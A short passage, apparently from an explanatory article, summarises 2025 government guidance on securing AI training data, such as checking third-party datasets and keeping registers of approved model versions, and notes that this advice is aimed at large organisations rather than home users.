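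CISA and its partners issued separate guidance on AI data in 2025. The guidance recommends checking third-party datasets when they arrive and considering cryptographic signatures, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*. Following it could help someone choose clean data for fine-tuning, but it isn't advice on repairing a model.

None of this guidance is meant for home users. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote for large organisations and government, and Martin R wrote for security professionals. Some of the advice, such as keeping a register of tested and approved model versions, requires staff that the bookkeeper doesn't have.
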